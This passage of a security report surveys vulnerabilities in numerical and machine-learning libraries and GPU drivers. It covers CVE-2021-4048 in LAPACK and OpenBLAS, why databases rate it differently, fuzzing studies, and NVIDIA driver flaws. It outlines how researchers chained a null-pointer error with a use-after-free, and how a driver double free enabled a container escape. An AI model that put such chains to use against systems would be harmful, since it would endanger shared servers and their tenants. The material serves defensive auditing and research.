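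Linux distributions then responded to the flaw at very different speeds. Mageia, a small distribution, had a fix by 26 December. According to OSV's *MGASA-2021-0586* (2021), the repaired LAPACK package is `3.9.0-3.1.mga8`, which backports the fix and keeps the old upstream version number. Red Hat updated Enterprise Linux 8 in November 2022 and a storage product a year later. Debian's *CVE-2021-4048* calls the flaw a "minor issue" that did not need its own security advisory, and lists the packages in Debian 11 as still vulnerable. Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-4048* (2021), last updated in August 2025, also lists Ubuntu 18.04 and 20.04 as still vulnerable.

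Julia's advisory came last, although the flaw had first surfaced in Julia. OSV's *JLSEC-2025-6* (2025) is dated 8 October 2025, one day after Julia's developers imported the record from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It lists nine Julia packages, most of which deliver compiled libraries to Julia users. Two have no fixed version. The list may be too broad, since two others contain the reference version of BLAS, which doesn't normally include LAPACK functions such as xLARRV. But the advisory links the LAPACK flaw to the names that Julia's package manager uses.

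### Auditing a SciPy wheel on paper

Version 1.7.2 of SciPy, a Python package of scientific routines that builds on NumPy, came out in November 2021, about a month after OpenBLAS 0.3.18 fixed the flaw. According to SciPy's release notes, its developers built the wheels for that version with OpenBLAS 0.3.17, the last release before the fix. Unless they had added Fischer's patch by hand, anyone who installed those wheels also installed the flaw.

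If a user runs pip-audit on an environment that contains this wheel, the tool correctly lists `scipy` at version 1.7.2 but does not list OpenBLAS, because that library is a vendored copy. The audit can still find the flaw if a database has an advisory for `scipy` itself.

OSV's *CVE-2021-4048* (2021) links the flaw to advisories from Julia and 11 Linux distributions, including AlmaLinux, Debian, openEuler, Red Hat, SUSE and Ubuntu. None of the advisories comes from PyPI, and the record itself lists only the source code repositories of OpenBLAS, LAPACK and Julia as affected. The audit therefore reports nothing for CVE-2021-4048, whether the user has SciPy 1.7.2 or a version with a repaired OpenBLAS.

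MITRE's *CVE-2021-4048*, the official record, lists the vendor as "n/a" and the product as "lapack", and mentions OpenBLAS only in the description. NVD's *CVE-2021-4048* adds formal product names for OpenBLAS, Julia, Fedora and several Red Hat products, but none for NumPy or SciPy. Yet Red Hat knew that both packages used OpenBLAS. Hoger searched Enterprise Linux 8 for software that depended directly on OpenBLAS and found only NumPy, SciPy and the image-processing library OpenCV.

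This gap does little harm for Red Hat's own packages. Red Hat's NumPy and SciPy share the system's copy of OpenBLAS, so one update fixes both, and a scanner that reads the system's package list can check for that update. The update would not fix the copy of OpenBLAS in a SciPy wheel from PyPI.

The missing warning would matter only to some users. SciPy's standard function for the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix uses routines that call xLARRV, while NumPy's equivalent uses a divide-and-conquer method that does not. Even a program that calls xLARRV is affected only when M is 0. An audit that detected the vendored copy would still need a reachability check to tell these cases apart.

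### Why the severity ratings differ

NVD gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.1 out of 10, which counts as critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2021-4048* gives it 5.9. Both scores come from the same formula and differ in only two of its inputs.

For a flaw like this one, the CVSS base score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place. The impact part is 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)), where C, I and A stand for losses of confidentiality, integrity (unauthorised changes to data) and availability. A high loss counts as 0.56 and no loss as 0. The exploitability part is 8.22 multiplied by four factors. Three are 0.85 for both raters, because both assume an attacker can work over a network, without an account or help from a user. The fourth is 0.77 if the complexity of the attack is low and 0.44 if it is high.

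| | NVD | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | None (0) |
| Loss of integrity | None (0) | None (0) |
| Loss of availability | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | High (0.44) |
| Impact part | 5.18 | 3.60 |
| Exploitability part | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Base score | 9.1 | 5.9 |

The two disagreements contribute about equally to the gap, 1.6 points for confidentiality and 1.7 for complexity.

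NVD's analysts work from public information, which here includes the CVE description's statement that the program could "possibly disclose portions of its memory". Under CVSS guidance, analysts should also assume a reasonable worst case when they score a library, since they can't know which programs will use it. For LAPACK, the worst case might be a website that computes eigenvectors of any matrix a visitor uploads, so a library with no network functions can have a score for attacks over a network.

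Red Hat doesn't give reasons for its two choices, but the code makes them plausible. xLARRV uses the stray number to control a loop and does not return it to the caller, so a crash is much more likely than a useful leak. An attacker would also need to find an application that lets outsiders trigger the M = 0 case. Red Hat also cautions that scores for open-source components depend on the version and on how each vendor builds them.

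Ubuntu's developers set a priority for their own updates and also show NVD's score. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, lists both "Priority: low" and "9.1 CRITICAL" in its tracking file, *CVE-2021-4048* (2021). JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2025-6*, an advisory built from NVD's record, uses the critical rating. The forecast likelihood of attack fits Ubuntu's low priority better. OpenCVE's *CVE-2021-4048* (2021) records an EPSS score of 0.00365 in July 2025, an estimated chance of about 0.4% that somebody would exploit the flaw within 30 days.

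An organisation that fixes critical flaws first would therefore treat this one as urgent or leave it for months, depending on which database its scanner uses. The lower ratings seem better justified for most users. A public service that runs SciPy on uploaded matrices, however, is closer to the case NVD scored, and its operators are likely to use wheels, which the audit did not score.

### NVIDIA's CUDA Toolkit

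stack.watch's *NVIDIA Cuda Toolkit*, a page that collects NVD's records for one product, lists 44 CVEs from November 2022 to January 2026. stack.watch's *NVIDIA*, a later page on the whole company, adds one from November 2026. Sorting the 45 by the component at fault gives a rather different picture from the total.

| Component | What it does | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| cuobjdump and nvdisasm | Display the contents of compiled GPU programs | 36 |
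| nvJPEG | Compresses and decodes JPEG images | 5 |
| Nsight tools, including an installer | Help developers measure and debug GPU programs | 4 |
| cuBLAS and the other linear algebra libraries | Multiply matrices, solve equations | 0 |

Four fifths of the flaws are in two disassemblers, tools that turn machine instructions back into readable text. A program that multiplies matrices does not need to run either. Exploiting the flaws usually requires a developer to open a malicious file with one of the tools. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found nine such flaws by running a fuzzer on the two programs for a month. NVIDIA fixed them in February 2025, and their severity scores range from 2.8 to 3.3.

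NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (September 2025) has 11 entries, eight for the disassemblers and three for nvJPEG. The databases list a fourth nvJPEG flaw from the same week, CVE-2025-23273, in which a crafted JPEG file makes the library divide by zero.

The nvJPEG flaws matter more to machine learning, because a training program may decode millions of images from strangers. In CVE-2025-23274, an image's dimensions overflow the integers that the encoder uses to compute array positions, so it reads outside the array. In CVE-2025-23272, a crafted JPEG file causes an out-of-bounds read that might expose data. Both kinds of memory error could also occur in a matrix routine, but these flaws are in image-handling code.

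Severity scores for numerical libraries also vary between databases. For CVE-2025-23275, the out-of-bounds write in nvJPEG, stack.watch shows a score of 4.2. The OSV record rates the losses of confidentiality and availability as high, and its ratings together give a score of 7.1 under the CVSS formula.

Distributions have also treated the same nvJPEG bulletin differently. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2025-23273* (2025) marks its CUDA packages as fixed on 14 October 2025, three weeks after the disclosure. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-23273* (2025) lists the supported releases as "needs evaluation", so a scanner that relies on Ubuntu's data may not return a definite result.

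The January 2026 bulletin covers four flaws in the Nsight tools. To exploit one, an attacker must get a malicious string into the path where someone installs the software. Another requires a person to run a particular script manually. The four flaws still score between 6.7 and 7.3, because a successful attack could run code or gain higher privileges. They raised the toolkit's average score from 3.6 in 2025 to about 7.2 in early 2026, although none of them is in a mathematical routine. Tenable's *NVIDIA CUDA Toolkit < 13.1 Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) checks only the toolkit's version number, so it can flag a machine where nobody uses Nsight.

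NVIDIA's latest CUDA Toolkit bulletin is dated 3 November 2026, and the one CVE from that date that stack.watch links to the toolkit is another division by zero in nvJPEG. Across all products, the number of CVEs NVIDIA reported rose from 174 in 2025 to 418 by mid-November 2026. Most of the recent ones are in higher-level software, such as programs that load model checkpoints unsafely. A few are in native code closer to the arithmetic, including an integer overflow in TensorRT, which runs trained models efficiently, and a buffer overflow in Warp, which compiles Python functions for the GPU.

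No advisories are listed under cuBLAS, which could mean that the library is well tested, that few outsiders have examined it, or that NVIDIA fixes its memory errors as ordinary bugs. The records alone aren't enough to tell which. A flaw may also be filed under another product's name, according to stack.watch.

### Intel's oneMKL

Intel's records follow a similar pattern on a smaller scale. stack.watch's *Intel Oneapi Math Kernel Library* lists seven CVEs since 2023. Four are search-path flaws, in which a program looks for a library in a folder where another user may have placed a malicious file. Two concern file permissions and access control in an installer. These flaws can be serious on a shared computer, and three of the seven CVEs have scores of 7.8, but they don't involve oneMKL's calculations.

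The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-31948, is a failure to validate input in versions before 2025.2. A user with an account on the machine could use it to cause a limited denial of service, and its score is 3.3. Intel does not identify the function or the kind of input, so a developer can't tell from the description whether a particular program is at risk.

The official PyTorch build that Chainguard examined included oneMKL 2024.2, which is in the affected range. An audit of that wheel would look up `torch`, but the advisory covers an Intel product. The static copy of oneMKL may not contain the faulty function, and a PyTorch user would have to ask Intel or PyTorch's developers whether it does.

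### When a crash counts as a vulnerability

The number of flaws an audit can find also depends on what maintainers regard as a security problem. Developers of numerical software often handle memory errors as ordinary bugs. LAPACK's list of known bugs includes an "out of bounds error in dgeev", a function that computes the eigenvalues of general matrices, and memory corruption in one of its C functions. Both entries give the affected release, the person who reported the bug and the correction, as they would for a wrong answer or a misprint.

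A bug report on GitHub describes a crash much like the one in Julia. The developers of MNE, a package for analysing recordings of brain activity, were testing it with unreleased builds of NumPy when NumPy's eigenvector function began to crash on Windows. They suspected a recent move to OpenBLAS 0.3.16, and filed an ordinary bug report so that others with the same problem could find it. Without the VulnDB entry, the flaw now listed as CVE-2021-4048 might well have remained an ordinary bug report too.

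Maintainers have good reasons for this approach. A numerical routine runs inside a larger program, and whoever calls it can normally do anything that program can do. Someone who can run arbitrary Python does not need a memory error to read a file or crash the process. NumPy's developers used this argument to dispute CVE-2021-33430, a buffer overflow that occurs when a program creates an array with too many dimensions. According to a note in the CVE's official description, they do not consider it a vulnerability because a user who could trigger it could most likely exhaust the machine's memory anyway. The description of CVE-2023-25399, a memory leak in SciPy, has a similar note, which adds that SciPy is not meant to be exposed directly to untrusted users or data.

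Checking also takes time. LAPACK's main routines test their arguments and return a negative code if one has an illegal value. Like BLAS routines, though, they can't check whether a matrix fits in the memory provided. SciPy's eigenvector functions normally reject matrices with infinite or undefined entries, but a programmer can turn the check off for speed, and the documentation warns that crashes may follow. On this view, whoever accepts the data should validate it.

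The argument works well for a researcher with a notebook, who can crash only their own work. It is weaker for an online service that accepts matrices, images or model inputs from the public. The service's users can't run Python, but they choose the values and often the sizes that reach the native code. If a user's input triggers an out-of-bounds read, the process may crash while handling other people's requests, or return some of their data. The service's developers could check the inputs, but only if they know which ones are dangerous. In the LAPACK case, they would have had to foresee that the library would fail on a permitted value of M, which it computes itself.

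NumPy's security guidance treats anyone who can freely call NumPy functions as having the full rights of the process. But it considers NumPy generally safe for array data from unprivileged users, provided that the program reads the data through safe functions, and it says that malicious values or sizes should never lead to a gain in privileges. For anything complicated, it recommends running the analysis in a sandbox. The commitment about malicious data is fairly strong, and it also depends on OpenBLAS, which runs much of NumPy's linear algebra.

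PyTorch's security policy leaves more to the operator, advising people who open a model to untrusted inputs to clean those inputs, restrict the model's permissions and keep their libraries up to date. The project does not treat the risks its policy discusses under secure use as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. TensorFlow's developers took a broader view of vulnerabilities in 2021 and 2022, when they published hundreds of CVEs for Google's framework, many of them for functions that crashed when an argument had an invalid shape. A dependency audit will therefore report far more flaws in a TensorFlow release from those years than in a PyTorch release of the same age, and much of the difference may come from the projects' policies.

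## Fuzzing experiments on numerical libraries

A library with few advisories can still have many bugs. In seven studies from 2025 and 2026, developers confirmed more than 250 previously unknown bugs in machine learning frameworks, their compilers and NVIDIA's GPU libraries. Most of the studies used fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for failures. In the studies that report CVEs, roughly one bug in seven received one. The researchers fuzzed only one BLAS library directly, cuBLAS, so the results are weaker evidence about OpenBLAS and oneMKL.

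### How to fuzz a numerical routine

A fuzzer for image files can change bytes at random and still reach much of the decoder. Random bytes are less useful for a matrix routine, which rejects most inputs at once because their shapes don't match. Fuzzers for numerical code therefore generate valid or nearly valid tensors and focus on unusual cases such as empty tensors, rare number types and very large dimensions.

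In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) adapted a general-purpose fuzzer, libFuzzer, to 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions. libFuzzer produces only strings of bytes, so they had a language model write a short program, called a harness, for each function to turn the bytes into arguments. The first byte selects the number type, the next sets the number of dimensions, others set the length of each dimension, and the rest supply the entries. Changing one byte can turn a 3 × 4 matrix into a 3 × 4 × 2 tensor. libFuzzer records which branches of the native code each input runs, keeps the inputs that reach new branches and alters those further. When the language model wrote harnesses without the functions' documentation, the share of valid PyTorch inputs fell from 65% to 34%.

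Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, wrote the rules for valid inputs as equations. For example, a convolution slides a small filter over an image, and the height of its output is (H + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1, where H is the height of the input, P the padding on each side, K the height of the filter, D the spacing between the filter's entries and S the size of each step. If H is 128, K is 5 and the other three are 1, the output has 126 rows. A constraint solver finds numbers that satisfy the rules. The fuzzer then excludes a value it has just used, so the solver has to find a different combination.

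To find bugs that don't crash the program, researchers use a memory checker, which tracks the memory a program has reserved and reports any access outside it. AddressSanitizer does this for CPU code, and NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer does it for GPU code.

Researchers use differential testing to find wrong answers, which memory checkers don't detect. They run the same calculation on two implementations, such as a CPU and a GPU, and compare the results. Small differences are normal, because computers round floating-point numbers and the two implementations may add them in a different order. In *May the Feedback Be with You!*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat two results a and b as equal if |a − b| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 × |b|. If b is 100, a difference of up to 0.101 passes. Developers still dismissed five of the team's reports because the differences were too small to matter.

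The bugs a fuzzer finds depend largely on how it checks for them. Li and colleagues ran GPU-Fuzz and NNSmith, an earlier fuzzer that compares results, on PyTorch in five four-hour runs each. NNSmith found an average of 293 numerical differences per run and no memory errors, while GPU-Fuzz found 26 memory errors and no numerical differences.

### An integer overflow in a size calculation

Suppose a routine enlarges an image to 65,600 rows and 65,600 columns, or 4,303,360,000 entries. If the program stores that total in a 32-bit integer, it keeps only the remainder after division by 4,294,967,296, which is 8,392,704. At four bytes per entry, it reserves about 34 MB of memory instead of 17 GB. The request succeeds, but the code that fills in the output uses 64-bit integers to compute each position from the row and column, so every position from the 129th row onwards is outside the reserved memory.

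Li and colleagues found a related bug in PyTorch's two-dimensional transposed convolution, a layer that neural networks use to enlarge images. The C++ code computed the number of entries correctly in 64 bits, copied it into a 32-bit integer and used the truncated number to decide how many GPU threads to start. Some threads then wrote outside the output array. The settings that caused this were extreme, but PyTorch's documentation allowed them.

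### Early studies

In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (2017), Xiao and colleagues collected the software dependencies of sample applications for the Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch frameworks to show how complex those dependencies were. They also described the risks that vulnerabilities in the frameworks' implementations posed to applications.

*IvySyn* (2022) tests the native functions of TensorFlow and PyTorch directly. The tool runs the developers' own tests until they reach a native function, then calls that function repeatedly with altered arguments of the right types. When one of these calls crashes, IvySyn builds a program that causes the same memory error through the framework's public functions. This step matters because a public function may reject the dangerous arguments before they reach the native code. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) could not include IvySyn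 in their comparison in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* because one of its dependencies was missing.

### Frameworks and compilers

A deep learning compiler rewrites a model's operations so that they run faster, often by merging several into one. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested the compilers in PyTorch and TensorFlow with a fuzzer called FUEL, which uses two language models. One generates small neural networks as tests. FUEL runs each network with and without the compiler and compares the results. The second model uses the outcome of each test to suggest what to try next.

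The team reported 104 bugs, 98 of them in PyTorch. Developers confirmed 93 and had fixed 53 by the time of the paper. In a 24-hour comparison on PyTorch, FUEL found eight bugs with 3,587 tests, while a conventional fuzzer, NeuRI, found two with 632,310. Language model use cost about $41 for the whole evaluation. When the team switched to two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, FUEL found eight bugs in 1,000 tests, up from six bugs. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind today's best, so current models could probably find more bugs.

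One of the bugs FUEL found, CVE-2025-46148, made PyTorch return wrong numbers without any error message. PyTorch's compiler merged three operations, assuming that a certain value was always positive, when it could also be zero. PyTorch's developers gave the bug their highest priority.

Zhang and colleagues started from 7,466 old PyTorch bug reports. Their tool, TransFuzz, uses language models to identify the mistake behind each report, find functions with a similar purpose and write tests that check those functions for the same mistake. It found 48 crashes in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's framework MindSpore, and 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, which include wrong results, misleading messages and slow performance. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs, and 23 of them had been in PyTorch for more than three years. About 29% of the silent bugs that TransFuzz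 flagged were false alarms. PyTorch's developers initially marked one false alarm as high priority, and concluded only after several rounds of discussion that it was an acceptable rounding difference.

Qin and colleagues ran their harnesses for eight hours on each function. Developers confirmed 41 of the 47 resulting reports but had fixed only eight. Some of the bugs were not memory-safety errors. For example, one PyTorch function that lists the ways to choose r items from n first built all n^r ordered selections and then discarded most of them, so a fairly small input could use up the machine's memory.

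Two other studies tested compilers that work with models from several frameworks. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 56 bugs, of which developers confirmed 42, after two weeks of fuzzing TVM and ONNX Runtime. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) reports 25 more in TVM, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, 15 that caused crashes and ten that produced wrong results. In one of those ten, PyTorch's compiler replaced the sum of a softmax with 1. Softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that sum to 1, so the replacement is correct in exact arithmetic, but with rounding the computed sum can be slightly below 1. The program then rounded the sum down to a whole number, which gives 0 without the compiler and 1 with it.

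### GPU code and NVIDIA's closed libraries

Fuzzers usually rely on recompiling a program to record which branches it runs, which is impossible without the source code. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026), in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, describe a fuzzer developed at NVIDIA that partly solves this problem for the company's closed libraries by inserting recording instructions into the GPU code as it loads. In cuBLAS, the fuzzer reached nearly four times as many GPU code paths with these instructions as without them. It doesn't record the part of a closed library that runs on the CPU.

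The pair tested nine open-source GPU programs and five NVIDIA libraries: cuBLAS, cuDNN (for neural network operations), and nvJPEG, nvJPEG2000 and nvTIFF (for images). They ran eight versions of the fuzzer on each target three times, for 24 hours each time, using 8,064 GPU hours in all. They found 43 bugs, 19 of them in NVIDIA's libraries (16 in the image libraries and three in cuDNN). By publication, NVIDIA had fixed all the bugs in the image libraries but none of those in cuDNN.

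The researchers found no bugs in cuBLAS. This is modest evidence that the library is well tested, which may be one reason for its lack of advisories. But they tested cuBLAS only through a single matrix multiplication program that took four integers as input, and the library has many other functions.

Most of the GPU bugs left no visible sign. A standard fuzzer without a GPU memory checker found 11 of the 43 bugs, all in code that runs on the CPU, and missed all 30 on the GPU. The GPU bugs included 13 accesses outside an array, 12 reads of memory the program had never written to, and five data races, in which threads use the same memory in an unpredictable order. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis report that Fuzz4Cuda, a fuzzer that detects only crashes, found five bugs in a month.

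Li and colleagues used GPU-Fuzz to test 13 types of operation in the frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baidu's PaddlePaddle, and reported 13 bugs. Seven were memory access violations, and five of those caused no error that a Python user would see. The team traced one of the five to cuSPARSE, NVIDIA's closed-source library for sparse matrices. Developers had confirmed all the bugs except the one in cuSPARSE.

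*CuFuzz* (2026), a separate project from NVIDIA's similarly named fuzzer, translates GPU code into CPU code so that ordinary memory checkers can test it. It found several new memory errors in a set of 14 GPU programs. CuFuzz needs source code for the translation, so it can't test NVIDIA's closed libraries.

Differential testing has also exposed disagreements between BLAS libraries. *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK* (2022) reports tests of two routines on seven versions of BLAS, including OpenBLAS, Intel's MKL and Apple's library. OpenBLAS 0.3.8 passed every test of the routine that computes a vector's length but failed some tests of the routine that finds the position of its largest entry. These failures are wrong results rather than memory errors, but a program that uses the returned position as an array index could then read the wrong data.

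### Finding bugs by reading the code

Language models can also look for bugs without running the code. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026), by Yang, Lin and colleagues, describes a tool called PHOENIX that follows tensors through PyTorch's Python, C++ and CUDA layers. It records properties such as shape and number type at each step, and a language model checks whether one layer relies on a condition that the previous layer never enforced. The team supplied 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 descriptions of common security weaknesses to guide the search.

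The paper's main example is PyTorch's EmbeddingBag function. The Python interface requires one of the function's arguments to have a single dimension in certain cases, but the C++ code did not check this. An analyser has to read both languages to find the flaw, because the rule appears only in the Python code and the check is missing from the C++ code.

PHOENIX found 31 bugs in PyTorch. Developers confirmed 26 of them and accepted 20 of the team's patches. The fuzzers in the comparison missed 30 of the 31, so PHOENIX's approach of reading code seems to complement fuzzing well.

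The table compares seven of the studies. The confirmed bugs include those that developers had already fixed.

| Study | Target | New bugs | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (FUEL) | PyTorch and TensorFlow compilers | 104 | 93 | 53 |
| *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* | TVM and ONNX Runtime | 56 | 42 | 24 |
| Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis | Nine GPU programs and five NVIDIA libraries | 43 | 43 | 40 |
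| Qin and colleagues | PyTorch and TensorFlow functions | 42 | 41 | 8 |
| Yang and colleagues (PHOENIX) | PyTorch source code | 31 | 26 | 20 |
| *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* | TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime | 25 | 19 | 7 |
| Li and colleagues | Operations in three frameworks | 13 | 12 | 1 |

### From a bug to an attack

A crash during fuzzing shows that a bug exists, but not that an attacker can use it. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis showed that testing a GPU function in isolation can give misleading results. On the nine open-source programs, this method raised 16 false alarms, all for combinations of arguments that the surrounding CPU code would never allow. It also missed eight of the 14 real GPU bugs, many of which began with a mistake on the CPU side, such as ignoring a failed memory request.

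An attacker may not be able to trigger even a genuine bug. A model's designer normally chooses the settings that triggered the overflow in PyTorch's transposed convolution, so a user who can only upload photographs probably couldn't cause it. A cloud service that runs its customers' models is more exposed, because the customers choose those settings. Writes outside an array would be the most serious cases. Li and colleagues point to earlier research in which such writes could change the instructions that a GPU runs, but they did not build an attack from their own bugs.

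Severity scores are not a reliable guide to how serious these bugs are. One of FUEL's bugs, CVE-2025-55559, has a score of 7.5, although the team observed TensorFlow's compiler stopping with an error on a model that ran normally without the compiler. TransFuzz's CVEs score at most 4.8, even though most of them are for crashes.

Code may still be unsafe even if a fuzzer finds no bugs in it. The best single version of NVIDIA's fuzzer found 36 of the 43 bugs, and another version found three that no other version found. All five data races it detected appeared whenever the program reached the faulty code, so the fuzzer may have missed races that depend on exact timing.

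### How many bugs receive a CVE

FUEL's 93 confirmed bugs led to 14 CVEs (15%). TransFuzz's 79 bugs led to 12 (also 15%), although developers may not have confirmed all 79. One of TransFuzz's CVEs is for a silent bug and the other 11 are for crashes, which is about 3% of its silent bugs and 23% of its crashes. An advisory database is therefore especially likely to lack bugs that give wrong results.

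The 15% estimate is rather generous, because researchers who obtain CVEs are likely to mention them. *GPU-Fuzz* lists no CVEs for its 12 confirmed framework bugs, and *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* lists none for its 19 NVIDIA library bugs. Including these bugs lowers the share to 13%. It would fall to 11% if none of Qin and colleagues' 41 confirmed bugs received a CVE. The share was probably higher in 2021 and 2022, when TensorFlow's developers published CVEs for many ordinary crashes.

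Developers fix many of the remaining bugs silently, without publishing an advisory. The 16 bugs that NVIDIA fixed in its image libraries may be examples, though some could have CVEs that the paper doesn't mention. The fuzzer found an out-of-bounds write in nvJPEG, and NVIDIA's September 2025 bulletin covers one there too. The nine low-severity flaws that Unit 42 found in NVIDIA's disassemblers all have CVEs, so whether a bug gets a CVE may depend as much on who finds it, and whether they ask for one, as on how dangerous it is.

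When developers fix a bug without publishing an advisory, users get the fix only if they happen to install the newer release. Those who pin an old version to keep results reproducible still have the bug.

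## Security research on GPU and accelerator drivers

Public records list far more flaws in GPU drivers than in numerical libraries. On 30 September 2026 NVIDIA announced 114 flaws in one bulletin, 98 of them in its "display driver", which runs all its GPUs, including data-centre cards with no screen attached. An audit of Python packages would report none of these flaws. Researchers have also developed more complete attacks from driver flaws than from most library bugs. In 2025 two researchers broke out of a container and took control of the server it ran on.

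### The driver's request interface

A program cannot change a GPU's page tables itself and has to go through the kernel driver. On Linux it does this using device files, which represent pieces of hardware. The program opens one and sends numbered requests, known as ioctls, each with a block of data. One request reserves GPU memory, another shares that memory with a different part of the driver, and others start or cancel work. The data can include sizes, addresses and references to objects that earlier requests created.

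Before acting on a program's request, the driver has to check that any size is within bounds, that any address belongs to the program that supplied it, and that any object still exists and no other thread is deleting it. Because the driver runs in kernel mode, one missing check can cause a memory error in the kernel.

Quarkslab, a French security company, found that users without special rights can send most of these requests. NVIDIA intended the requests for its own closed libraries, such as `libcuda.so`, but any program can send them directly. A check in PyTorch or `libcuda.so` therefore does not protect the kernel from a hostile program. An administrator cannot block the device files without also stopping every program that computes on the GPU.

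To exploit a driver flaw, an attacker must usually already be able to run code on the machine, which tends to lower the flaw's severity rating. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) rates all 15 flaws in NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin as low, although the worst could let an attacker execute code. This requirement is an obstacle on a personal workstation, but every customer of a rented GPU server can already run code on it. OSG (2026), a consortium that connects research computing clusters, told its members that month to start by updating GPU machines that are shared or run outsiders' programs.

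### How a container gets its driver

A container image for machine learning usually includes Python, PyTorch and the CUDA runtime. It has no kernel driver and normally no `libcuda.so` either. That library has to work with the host's kernel driver, and the person who builds the image doesn't know which driver the host will have.

Each time a container starts, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, a program on the host, makes the GPU's device files available inside it and adds the host's own copies of `libcuda.so` and related files. The container's programs can then send the same requests to the kernel driver as any other program on the host, and the container's isolation does not filter them.

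A team might scan a container image, find no flaws and run it on two servers, one with driver 580.95.05, which includes the October 2025 fixes, and one with 570.172.08, which does not. The scan result is the same for both because the files that differ are not in the image. A scan inside the running container would do better, because the full file name of `libcuda.so` normally ends in the driver's version number.

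Some container images include a copy of `libcuda.so` from a compatibility package that lets newer CUDA programs run on an older kernel driver. A scanner can find this copy, but it may be years newer than the kernel driver.

### Two flaws in the Linux driver

Quarkslab's researchers tested the requests that allocate and manage memory, and found two flaws that an ordinary program can trigger.

CVE-2025-23300 is a null-pointer error. For each block of memory, the driver keeps a record that points to the GPU the block belongs to. Some blocks belong to no GPU, so their pointer is empty, but one part of the driver used it without checking. By itself, the error causes only a crash, in which the kernel kills the process that made the request.

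CVE-2025-23280 is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The driver has a shared index of operations in progress, and it stored each entry in temporary memory belonging to the process that made the request. If a crash interrupts the operation, as the null-pointer error does, Linux releases that memory but the index still points to it. The researchers combined the two bugs to read and write kernel memory from an unprivileged process, which is normally enough to take over the machine. They tested a server edition of the driver on a laptop, so they did not show that the attack would work equally well on a GPU server.

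NVIDIA fixed both flaws in October 2025 by adding the missing check and storing the index entry somewhere safer. Quarkslab noticed that only one function used the safer storage, so other functions may still be vulnerable if a different bug interrupts them, although the team did not test this.

Quarkslab and NVIDIA differ slightly on the CVE numbers for the flaws Quarkslab found. Quarkslab calls the null-pointer error CVE-2025-23300, while NVIDIA's acknowledgements credit Quarkslab's researcher with CVE-2025-23280 and CVE-2025-23330. The October bulletin includes all three.

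### From a container to the host

*CUDA de Grâce*, a talk at the security conference Hexacon by Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025) of IBM's X-Force research group, demonstrated an attack from inside a container. The attack exploited a double free they had found in NVIDIA's driver, an error in which code releases the same block of memory twice. Two parts of the kernel may then use that block for different purposes. The double free resulted from a race condition, so it occurs only if two operations overlap in a particular way.

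The attack requires running a program in a container with GPU access. From there, the researchers escaped the container and took control of the host, from which they could access other tenants' containers. According to a review published with a summary of the talk, they did this on a live Azure AI service.

The flaw is probably CVE-2025-23282, which NVIDIA credits to the pair and GCVE's *CVE-2025-23282* (2025) classifies as a double free. NVIDIA fixed it in the same October update as Quarkslab's flaws, and heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* found no reports of attacks at the time. The pair also found CVE-2025-33219, listed in NVIDIA's January 2026 driver bulletin.

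NVIDIA gave CVE-2025-23282 a CVSS score of 7.0. That score is based on an "unchanged scope", meaning the damage stays within the part of the system that the flawed component manages. A container escape arguably reaches beyond that part. Changing only the scope setting raises the score to 7.8.

### Comparing two builds of the Windows driver

NVIDIA does not publish the source code of its Windows driver, so *Reversing NVIDIA's CVE-2026-24190*, by the security company LevelBlue, compares build 596.21, from April 2026, with build 596.36, the security release from May. LevelBlue used software to match functions across the two builds, then examined 35 complex functions that had changed and identified 19 security fixes.

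Most of the fixes correct the same mistake in fourteen request-handling functions, which read complicated data from the calling program before checking that the request had the right form. The new build first checks each request for a fixed number. Any program can send the number once its author knows it, so this is closer to a format check than to the authentication LevelBlue describes. Another fix keeps two kinds of request from overwriting the same pointer. A third makes sure that an object is ready for use and that the driver isn't already deleting it.

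LevelBlue assigns all of these to CVE-2026-24190, which allows an ordinary program to gain higher privileges. It links two smaller changes to other CVEs. One lowers a size limit from 864 to 848 bytes to prevent an out-of-bounds write. The other releases a lock after an error so that a malformed request can't leave other threads waiting forever.

This is weaker evidence than the two demonstrations on Linux, because LevelBlue did not build an attack and had to infer which change belonged to which CVE. NVIDIA credits two researchers at Seoul National University with discovering CVE-2026-24190.

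Once NVIDIA releases a fix, attackers too can compare the old and new versions to look for the flaw, and machines that update late are exposed in the meantime. The delay can be longer for people who get drivers from their computer's manufacturer. According to CERT-Bund (2025), the German government's computer emergency team, NVIDIA published its bulletin on 24 July 2025, Dell published its notice a day later, and Lenovo published its own on 13 August.

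### The Container Toolkit

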